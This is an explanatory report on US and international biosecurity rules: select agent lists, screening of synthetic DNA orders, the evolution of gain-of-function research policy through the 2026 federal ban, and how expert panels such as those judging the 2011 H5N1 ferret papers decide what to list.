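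The Department of Health and Human Services lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and plants. Some agents appear on both lists. For the human list, the law requires officials to consider how badly an agent affects health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. They may add other criteria they think appropriate. Unlike the Australia Group, the departments can change their lists without anyone else's consent, but they must review them every two years and publish changes as regulations.

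The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (2024) amended and republished its part of the list in December 2024. At the same time, the two departments removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. All three are still on the Australia Group's list, so an American laboratory can keep them without registering as a select agent laboratory but may need a licence to send them abroad. The difference can make sense, because guarding every laboratory that holds the bacteria may not be worth the expense, while a foreign buyer's interest in them may still deserve an official's attention.

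A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must register, accept inspections and obtain approval before transferring the agent. The FBI checks the records of each person who will have access. The laboratory must also report any theft, loss or accidental release immediately. Possessing an agent without registering can lead to up to five years in prison, or ten for people barred from having access. Officials can also impose large fines or suspend a registration.

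In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections that year. The programme barred 18 people after background checks, approved 231 transfers and notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation, but it did not suspend or revoke any registration. The programme's figures for 2025 show 164 final inspection reports, issued in an average of 19 working days.

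The programme also reports that, since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and nobody in the general public has fallen ill because of select agent work in a registered laboratory. That is a good safety record, but there is no comparison group of similar laboratories without the rules, so it can't establish how much the list contributed. It is clearer that officials can run such a system, since they know which institutions hold the listed agents and who may enter the rooms where they are kept.

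They know much less about everything else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no other federal law on laboratory safety and security carried enforceable penalties. The remaining rules were mostly conditions of federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory working on an unlisted organism could fall outside them altogether. The select agent rules control the handling of agents but leave scientists free to publish what they learn from them. Some experiments with listed agents need approval in advance, which adds a short list of activities to the list of organisms.

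### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists often order DNA from a company instead of extracting it from an organism. The customer sends the sequence as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule. Companies can't check an order against a list of organisms until the list is translated into sequences, so they keep databases of "sequences of concern", drawn largely from the genomes of agents on the Australia Group, select agent and other official lists.

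Screening software compares each order with the database. If it finds a close match, a specialist decides whether the match matters, and the company may ask who the customer is and why they need the material. A public-health laboratory developing a diagnostic test can usually give a good answer, so the review depends partly on the customer's purpose.

Much of DNA screening began as self-regulation. In 2009 several large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The companies decide what goes into their databases and can update them much faster than a government can amend a regulation. But two companies may treat the same order differently, and a manufacturer outside the consortium may not screen at all.

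The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010. It tried to strengthen this guidance in 2024 with a framework under which researchers with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they screened their orders. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for enforcement instead of reliance on companies' declarations. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory, including for companies whose customers receive no federal funds.

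Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement across the EU. Its list of "biotechnology products of concern" includes synthetic DNA containing sequences of concern and the benchtop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. Sellers would have to check the order and the customer. The European Parliament and the member governments would have to approve the proposal before it became law.

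Mandatory screening would deal with manufacturers that do not screen, but it would not determine which sequences belong in the database. A law that based the database on existing agent lists would have the same weaknesses as those lists.

### Three cases that defeat matching by name

Agent lists are useful because an organism's name, which mainly reflects its ancestry, usually indicates how dangerous it is. But the danger depends on what the organism can do, and the name can fail to indicate that in at least three ways.

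If an unlisted agent acquires the dangerous property of a listed one, an official who looks up its name will find nothing. The Australia Group has partly closed this gap by covering genetically modified organisms that contain certain genes from listed agents. But this clause does not cover an unlisted organism that acquired the property another way, such as through natural evolution. Defenders of lists can reply that officials will add the organism once they know about it, and that catch-all controls can cover suspicious exports in the meantime. The neosaxitoxin case supports them, since members did eventually list the toxin, though American law was slow to follow. The reply is weaker for laboratory security because the select agent rules have no catch-all.

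A fragment of a listed agent can be harmless. Many genes in a dangerous bacterium do routine work that harmless bacteria also need done, and a company that stopped every order for such genes would obstruct a great deal of ordinary biology. The Australia Group's rules allow for this more in bacteria and fungi than in viruses. For listed bacteria and fungi, they cover a gene only if it is specific to the organism and is either a significant hazard or could make another organism more harmful. For listed viruses, they cover any gene specific to the virus, whatever it does. Members have also exempted most sequences from certain strains of *E. coli*, and control only those that code for a toxin.

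These refinements make the list more accurate but harder to apply. An exporter may need a specialist to judge whether a gene could make something else more harmful. The United States had to clarify its wording in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). With enough such exceptions, an agent list becomes a rule about biological function that is organised by agent name.

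**A designer produces a sequence with no close natural relative.** The Australia Group's list covers listed agents even when someone has synthesised them from scratch, but an official must be able to recognise the result as a listed agent. If a new sequence resembles nothing in the database, screening software has nothing to match. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that screening programs had missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. After an update, the programs flagged about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The team did this on computers and did not make the proteins. Its designs started from known proteins, so the result is weak evidence of how well software would recognise a harmful design with no such starting point.

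One alternative is to screen for what a sequence does. Under the 2024 US framework, screening was due to expand in October 2026 to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from unlisted organisms. That would help with the first two cases, but nobody yet knows what a wholly new design does, so the company would have to rely on a prediction.

The case for lists is strongest in these fields. A researcher can look up a name before starting work and know whether she needs a permit, and a prosecutor can prove which organism was in the freezer. It would be much harder, and arguably unfair, to convict someone because an expert's software later predicted that her sequence was dangerous. Lists also take little work to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its new control on protein-making machines to produce about 40 extra licence applications a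 year, each requiring roughly half an hour of paperwork. That estimate leaves out the time applicants spend waiting, but few rules based on biological judgement could require so little paperwork.

These advantages justify continuing to base criminal penalties and routine licences on named agents. They are a weaker reason to limit DNA screening to named agents, because a false alarm in screening usually leads to a question rather than a prosecution. A company can reasonably act on an uncertain prediction if the customer can resolve the uncertainty by explaining the work.

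## Lists of experiments from 2004 to the US policy of 2026

In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to develop a contraceptive for wild mice reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had accidentally made mousepox more deadly. Their altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people and was not a select agent, so an official with an agent list would have had no reason to look at the project. Readers worried that someone might use the result to make a human virus more dangerous. A rule that addresses that worry has to name the experiment or its outcome, as an activity list does.

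The paper helped prompt the US National Research Council to convene a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. It named seven classes of experiment:

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a microbe more harmful
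- making a pathogen spread more easily
- changing which species a pathogen infects
- helping an agent evade diagnosis or detection
- helping someone turn an agent into a weapon

The committee did not tie these seven classes to particular organisms or propose to ban any of them. It wanted informed scientists to discuss such work before anyone did it, or at least before anyone published it in full. University biosafety committees would do most of the reviewing, with advice from a new national board.

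### Combining experiments with agents

After creating the national board, the government did not adopt binding rules on dual-use research until 2012, following a dispute over whether to publish two papers on bird flu. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the board probably had not anticipated what a problematic paper would look like until it saw those two. Officials later rewrote the rules several times.

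| Version | Agents covered | Work covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any | Seven classes of experiment | Recommended review |
| Policies of 2012 and 2014 | 15 agents and toxins | Seven outcomes | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Making them more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new federal funding |
| Framework of 2017 | Pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Enhancing their spread or virulence | Review by the health department before funding |
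| Policy of 2024, Category 1 | More than 100 agents and toxins | Nine outcomes | Review by the institution and the funder |
| Policy of 2024, Category 2 | Pathogens with pandemic potential | Enhancing or recreating them | Additional review by a government department |
| Executive order, 2025 | Any | The seven outcomes, if they could seriously harm society | Federal funding suspended |
| Policy of 2026 | Any | The seven outcomes, if they could seriously harm society | Federal funding banned, or allowed after review if the risk is lower |

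The seven outcomes in the 2012 policy differed slightly from the Fink report's seven classes. Officials dropped the class about weapons and combined drug resistance with evading detection. They added two outcomes, making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. The policy applied only if scientists could reasonably anticipate one of the seven outcomes in work with one of 15 named agents and toxins. A 2014 policy required universities to identify such projects themselves.

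Combining the two kinds of list made the rules easy to apply, since a laboratory that held none of the 15 agents did not need to forecast anything. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, point out that all 15 were also select agents, so the scientists working with them were used to assessing risks and dealing with government oversight. But the 2012 policy would not have covered the mousepox experiment that had helped start the effort, because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents.

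### From misuse to pandemics

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes how the bird flu papers and later reports of laboratory mishaps had shifted attention towards accidents. This changed which experiments mattered most. A scientist worried about misuse may object to publishing a result on a harmless microbe, but the main concern about accidents is a new pathogen that could infect a laboratory worker and spread.

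The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework had no agent list, but its definition excluded pathogens already circulating in nature. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's scientific panel, thought its principles were reasonable but its review process could be improved.

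Few projects reached the health department's reviewers. Funding agencies forwarded a project only if they could reasonably anticipate that it would create such a pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for having no standard for "reasonably anticipated". Without one, a reviewer could require near certainty or only a plausible chance and still claim to be following the framework.

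The Covid-19 pandemic exposed another limit. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*, the virus killed a low proportion of the people it infected but did enormous damage because it was so contagious. The government's advisory board therefore proposed also reviewing work on pathogens without a high fatality rate, and it discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. It had begun this revision in January 2020 but set it aside during the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023).

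The resulting policy, published in May 2024, had two categories. Category 1 kept the combination of agents and outcomes but enlarged both lists. Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework and lowered its threshold to pathogens likely to spread widely and cause moderate to severe disease. It also added immune evasion to the properties that counted as an enhancement, and covered giving pandemic potential to a pathogen that lacked it. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, planned to require annual reports on Category 1 projects and twice-yearly reports on Category 2 projects.

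According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would have sent more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules for more than a decade, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

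### Two disputes over whether the rules applied

One dispute was about bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, that NIH funded through the New York organisation EcoHealth Alliance. NIH officials denied that this was gain-of-function research under their rules, because nobody expected the viruses to infect people. Critics, including Senator Rand Paul, used the term in its ordinary sense of giving an organism a new ability. The viruses were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source, but that did not settle which definition officials should have used.

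In October 2021 NIH told Congress that one modified virus had made laboratory mice sicker than expected, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the accusation. Neither NIH nor EcoHealth had any reason to treat the result as predictable. Like the mousepox team, the researchers learned the outcome from the experiment itself. A rule based on anticipated outcomes can easily miss such a project at the funding stage.

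A year later, Boston University and critics of its research disagreed about what to compare an altered virus with. In October 2022 scientists there described a laboratory-made coronavirus that combined features of the original pandemic strain and the omicron variant. It killed fewer mice than the original strain but more than omicron. The university said the work had made the original virus less dangerous, so nothing had been enhanced. Critics compared the new virus with omicron, the variant then infecting people, and concluded the opposite.

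Officials at NIH's infectious disease institute complained that the university should have consulted them first. The university replied that it had no duty to do so because it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved them. The dispute therefore depended on which virus counts as the starting point and who funded the work, neither of which affects the hazard.

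The virus was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy. The 2017 framework required officials to decide whether it was enhanced and how virulent it was likely to be. Category 2 of the 2024 policy covered immune evasion and moderate disease, which would have made review more likely, but only if the work had federal funding. The 2026 policy deals with part of the funding problem but does not specify a starting point for comparison.

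### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order kept the seven outcomes from 2012, removed the agent list, and added a condition that the work could have significant consequences for society.

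The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some experts had told *Science* the order's wording was vague and could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. By July 2025 NIH had suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that some of the research had long been considered essential to public health. According to Godbold and colleagues, NIH-funded scientists and NIH's own policy office reportedly found the criteria hard to apply consistently.

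### What the policy of July 2026 bans

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its drafters describe it as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", but only the list of agents has gone. The seven outcomes remain:

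1. enhancing an agent's harmful consequences
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of an immunisation
3. conferring resistance to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping the agent evade detection
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it
5. altering the species or tissues it can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible
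7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

Some of these are wider than before. Work that disrupted immunity used to be exempt if it had a clinical or agricultural justification, but the new wording omits that exception. A footnote adds mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) to the first outcome. "Biological agent" now covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials, which, read literally, includes bread mould.

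The condition about society has to exclude most of this harmless work. "Significant negative societal consequences" means a substantial negative effect on, for example, public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. The drafters' examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and enough hospital admissions to impair the health system. The effect can also be an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. The mousepox result could therefore qualify even though the virus itself was no threat to people.

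Whether a project is ineligible for federal money or only needs review depends on how likely it is to produce one of the seven outcomes. It is dangerous gain-of-function research, and ineligible, if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them. It is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after review, if it only "could potentially result in" one. Both definitions use the same outcomes and the same condition about society.

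The drafters gave some help with the lower limit. They define having the potential for an outcome as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. They did not define "substantial risk", so nothing in the text shows where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial one. Resnik's question, whether a five per cent chance is enough or ten, mattered less when the answer decided only who would review a project. The answer now decides whether an agency may fund it at all.

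If scientists at the public-health laboratory propose an experiment to create a version of their virus that escapes the current vaccine, they are seeking the second outcome, and the proposal is banned if the result could seriously harm society. If they instead want to test a new drug and think there is a small chance that the virus will become resistant, the lead scientist must decide whether that chance is too small to mention, large enough for review or large enough for a ban. Other scientists may reasonably choose differently.

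The policy also does not explain whether a large enough benefit would take a project out of the banned category. It states that some research should not happen in any circumstances, but a footnote to the definition tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm to society. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but it does not make clear how officials will treat basic research that might lead to such products years later.

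### Review, attestation and penalties

The lead scientist on every federal proposal in the life sciences must state in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits before applying. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the funding agency is considering the proposal, the scientist and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

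The proposal then goes to a single national body with members from fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. Federal agencies will set up this body, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts, although the drafters call it an independent third party. The body should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited case, and publish an annual report. The funding agency makes the final decision.

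Under the review introduced in 2017, reviewers could support work that deliberately enhanced a dangerous pathogen if they thought the benefits justified it and the laboratory was safe. The new body instead checks that the research will not meet the definition of dangerous work. If an approved experiment unexpectedly appears to meet it, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. This provision would have applied to surprises like the mousepox result, but only after they occurred.

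Each year, the national body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations (statements that a project does not fall under the policy), but it does not have to audit any. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalty, even without dishonesty. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal commentary, also identifies possible liability under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly making false claims for government money.

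These penalties give a cautious scientist reason to flag anything doubtful, since the policy punishes missed risks but not needless reports. But flagging a project delays it and might lead to its rejection, so she may prefer to work on something else. Even before the policy appeared, Godbold and colleagues thought uncertainty was probably making scientists hesitate to propose important research on how pathogens spread and cause disease.

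Institutions that receive federal funding for the life sciences must assess all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report potential and actual dangerous gain-of-function research each year. Boston University could no longer treat a self-funded experiment as entirely outside the rules. But the policy only encourages institutions to stop such work and those without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Its drafters acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation.

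The policy also covers research abroad. Agencies may not fund work in a "country of concern", or work outside the United States by institutions or people of concern. The policy abolished an existing list, but the government will publish a new list of these entities. Agencies must also assess the risks and local oversight of potentially harmful projects in other countries.

### Research done only on computers

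The prohibition does not cover developing or using a computer model to design a biological agent, as long as the design stays on the computer and the project does not involve an entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent and the work would meet either definition. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and artificial intelligence.

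This boundary is practical because officials can usually tell whether a proposal includes laboratory work. It also protects much ordinary modelling. But it fits poorly with the drafters' concern about information hazards, since a design can be dangerous to publish before anyone has made it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* noted that a month earlier the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of reach. If Congress required screening, a DNA manufacturer would check an order for a dangerous design, but the policy would not restrict the model that produced it.

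### When the policy takes effect

The deadlines are confusing because two sections of the policy give agencies different amounts of time to issue guidance. Section 1 gives them 180 days to issue guidance on how they will apply the policy, while section 4 gives them 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions (17 November 2026, counting from the date on the policy). Section 4 also gives them 90 days to set up the national review body (18 October 2026). Institutions have 180 days to form their own committees and appoint the responsible official (16 January 2027).

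Press accounts give different dates partly because they count from different days. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the start date, which matches 120 days from 20 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counted from the release on 28 July, which would move the guidance deadline to 25 November.

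By early October 2026 none of these deadlines had passed, and no agency guidance or announcement of the review body had been found. Under NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency had already flagged remain on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place. Some have therefore been suspended for more than a year under a definition that officials have yet to explain in detail. In August NIH (2026) published a separate draft biosafety policy, which would cover all biohazards and replace its older rules on genetic engineering. Comments are due by 19 October.

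### Supporters and critics

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complicated and subjective ones. By this account, scientists no longer need to work out which of several overlapping rules applies. In a joint statement, HHS and the Department of Education also presented the policy as a way to protect taxpayers, and HHS urged other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research.

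Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has criticised such research for years, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He argued that no number of lists could cover every possibility, so case-by-case review of the grey areas was an advantage. He also supported making the lead scientists responsible, who know their experiments better than any official. But they also have the most to lose from a positive attestation, which is a reason for the audits and for outside reviewers who can question their forecasts.

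ASM (2026) said it supported strong oversight, but that the policy's definitions were broad, the penalties high and the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It warned that the policy would stop work needed to prepare for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson dismissed this as nonsense, since the seven categories went back to the Fink report. Most of them did, but the Fink committee wanted scientists to discuss such experiments. The 2026 policy denies them federal money, so its categories need to be narrower than those used for a review.

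ASM's complaint about ambiguity is well founded, because the policy does not define the risk that separates the two kinds of research. Its prediction about outbreak preparedness is less certain, because a narrow reading of "substantial risk" and of the condition about society could leave nearly all existing research eligible. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, said the outcome could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believed the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general, but the text does not establish that motive.

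Godbold and colleagues provide some evidence of how hard the definition is to apply. They found 20,099 papers that used "gain of function" in the title or abstract, and more than 73 per cent concerned human genes and did not mention a microbe. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work, of which 59 were reviews or commentary and 86 were experimental. Of the experimental papers, 47 were about drug resistance, and 15 of the others met the criteria. The term is also a poor way to find dangerous research. The team identified 62 other relevant papers on the functions of harmful genetic sequences, and only a dozen used the term.

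The same team asked three biodefence specialists, each with more than 15 years' experience, to judge 22 papers on viruses. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), the specialists agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, but split on the remaining seven. The sample is small and presumably contains a larger share of difficult cases than an ordinary set of grant applications. But the experiments' results were already known, which gave the specialists an advantage over anyone applying the policy to a proposal.

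### How wide should the definition be?

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose scientists propose 100,000 projects in a year and 20 are truly of concern. A narrow list flags 2,000 projects and catches 15 of the 20, while a broad definition flags 10,000 and catches 19.

| | Narrow list | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Projects flagged | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous projects caught | 15 | 19 |
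| Dangerous projects missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 1,985 | 9,981 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.75% | 0.19% |

Almost every flag is wrong under either rule because dangerous projects are rare. The figure of 20 is made up, but people on different sides of the debate agree that the category is small. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) reported in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* that a workshop of scientists with varied opinions concluded that such research was a very small fraction of biology. Lipsitch also called it a small category in his interview with Mounk, *Marc Lipsitch on Playing Pandemic Roulette in the Lab*.

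The broad definition catches four more dangerous projects but raises 8,000 more flags, or 2,000 for each additional catch. If a full review of each flag takes 20 hours of expert time, each additional catch takes 40,000 hours, about 20 years of work for one person. This could still be worthwhile if one of the four projects might start a pandemic, but not if the worst likely result were a minor laboratory infection. The percentages alone cannot show whether the broad definition is worth using, because they don't measure how much harm a missed project would do.

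The burden of a broad definition also depends on what happens after a project is flagged. If a competent reviewer can clear a harmless project in half an hour, catching each additional dangerous project takes only 1,000 hours of review. If a flag suspends work for a year, the broad definition delays nearly 10,000 harmless projects, some of which may be developing treatments.

In principle, the 2026 policy provides for a quick first check of every proposal by scientists and their institutions, who send only those with a real potential for danger to the national body. If a half-hour check of the 10,000 flagged projects dismissed 9,500 and the other 500 received a full review, the total would be 15,000 hours, less than the 40,000 needed to review all 2,000 projects on the narrow list. But if frightened institutions forwarded all 10,000, a single national body would have to deal with 40 every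 working day.

Audits would do little to find the project that the broad definition missed. If the national body examined 22,500 of the 90,000 unflagged projects, it would still have only a one in four chance of including that project. Audits are more useful for deterring scientists from making false statements.

The quick first check must keep the dangerous projects and dismiss the rest, but experienced specialists disagreed about almost a third of the papers in Godbold's test. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* recommended that agencies adopt a transparent procedure with objective, defined criteria that human experts or AI systems could use. Such criteria could at least show whether two reviewers disagree about the likelihood of an outcome, the choice of starting virus or the harm to society. Agencies could address the first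 two in their guidance by stating how likely an outcome must be to count as a substantial risk and which existing virus a new one should be compared with.

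## How experts draw up lists and why they disagree

Governments usually ask a panel of experts to decide what goes on an agent list or an activity list. Experts who know the biology equally well can still disagree, as Godbold's three biodefence specialists did over almost a third of their papers. Some disagreements are about facts that better evidence can settle, such as how likely an experiment is to make a virus more contagious. Others are about values, which evidence cannot settle, such as how much useful science a country should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster.

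### From criteria to a finished list

A panel normally begins by choosing criteria, such as how ill an agent makes people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. It then has to decide how much weight to give each one, which the BWC negotiators of the 1990s never did.

The choice of weights makes a large difference. Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007), in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, compare anthrax with the 1918 influenza strain. Inhaled anthrax usually kills people who do not realise they have been exposed, but it generally does not spread between people. The 1918 strain killed only about 4 per cent of the people it infected, but it spread so widely that 20 to 40 million died within a year. US officials did not add the 1918 strain to the select agent list until October 2005, although anthrax was already on it.

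Scoring forces a panel to state its weights. In this invented example, experts have scored two agents out of ten on three criteria.

| | Severity | Spread | Lack of treatment | Average | Average with severity counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Agent B | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Agent B ranks as more dangerous if the criteria count equally, but Agent A does if severity counts double. Experts could accept every score in the table and still disagree about which agent to list first. The panel also has to choose how to combine the scores. Averaging lets a high score for severity make up for a low one for spread, whereas multiplying would move an agent that hardly spreads well down the ranking. Finally, someone has to pick the score above which an agent goes on the list, and that choice depends on whether listing an agent bans work with it or requires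 people to fill in a form.

Panels often collect their scores using the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each member answers the same questions privately and gives reasons. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and members may revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the median answer and the spread. Because the answers are anonymous, prominent members have less sway over the others and can change their own minds more easily.

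Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a certain kind of experiment will make a virus more contagious, and their first answers run from 1 to 60 per cent. Their reasons show that half were thinking of spread among laboratory animals and half of spread among people. The organiser rewrites the question, and the answers now run from 5 to 20 per cent. Clearing up the misunderstanding was useful, but some members may have moved towards the middle only because they did not want to be outliers, and if nobody has relevant data, the narrower range is still a guess.

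The World Health Organization (WHO) has used Delphi rounds and weighted criteria to choose priority diseases for research. Its 2018 list included "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. The entry makes sense on a list that guides research funding, but a laboratory inspector couldn't use it because it doesn't identify a pathogen to check for.

Most official lists come from committees that meet, hear evidence and negotiate a text all the members can sign. Committees can discuss what a rule is for, which is hard to do through a questionnaire, but they can also cover up disagreements with vague phrases. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the US board that the Fink report had called for, proposed the "reasonably anticipated" test that later US policies adopted. The board called applying the test a "subjective and challenging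 task", according to Harris, and added seven categories of experiment as a guide.

NIH later tested this approach on research in its own laboratories. The initial screening flagged 101 of 3,444 projects in one study and 12 of 734 in another. After further review, experts decided that only two met the definition. So a broad first check followed by expert review can be manageable. The figures do not show whether the reviewers were right, because there was no independent record of which projects were dangerous.

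### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the autumn of 2011 the NSABB had to judge two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to find out whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both.

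In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained why in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013). They unanimously agreed that the potential harm of full publication was unusually large and outweighed the benefits. They also admitted that earlier definitions of research of concern had lacked specificity and concrete examples. The board had helped write those definitions and now had a real case to test them on.

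The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including researchers involved in the work and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the papers in full and in shortened form and came to the opposite view, preferring full publication once specialists had reviewed laboratory safety and someone had explained the research to the public. The group was not unanimous. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, did not support publishing in full.

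The two groups differed partly because the Geneva meeting looked harder at whether withholding the details would work. Its participants saw no practical way to share the details with only the many scattered laboratories that needed them. Some also pointed out that the methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. On this view, someone could consider the details dangerous and still favour publication, because secrecy would hinder health laboratories more than a capable attacker. This argument is weaker if the likely attacker is a novice.

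The WHO planned a wider discussion of the social questions, but nobody had defined a procedure for weighing health benefits against security risks. A commentary, *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, asked how participants would do this once they included people with more varied opinions.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers, along with unpublished information about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on each side.

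| Question | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the details? | No, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly harmful and able to spread by air | Yes, because they seemed to spread by air and to be as harmful as the original strain |
| Would the details help to protect people? | They might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and surveillance was too slow |
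| Does preparing for a pandemic depend on international cooperation? | Yes | Yes |

The members therefore disagreed mainly about facts. They had read the same manuscript but differed on how harmful the altered virus was. This was possible partly because, according to the WHO's account of its meeting, neither team had designed its experiments to measure harmfulness or the degree of transmissibility. Further experiments might have answered the question, but they would have been the kind of work that people were worried about.

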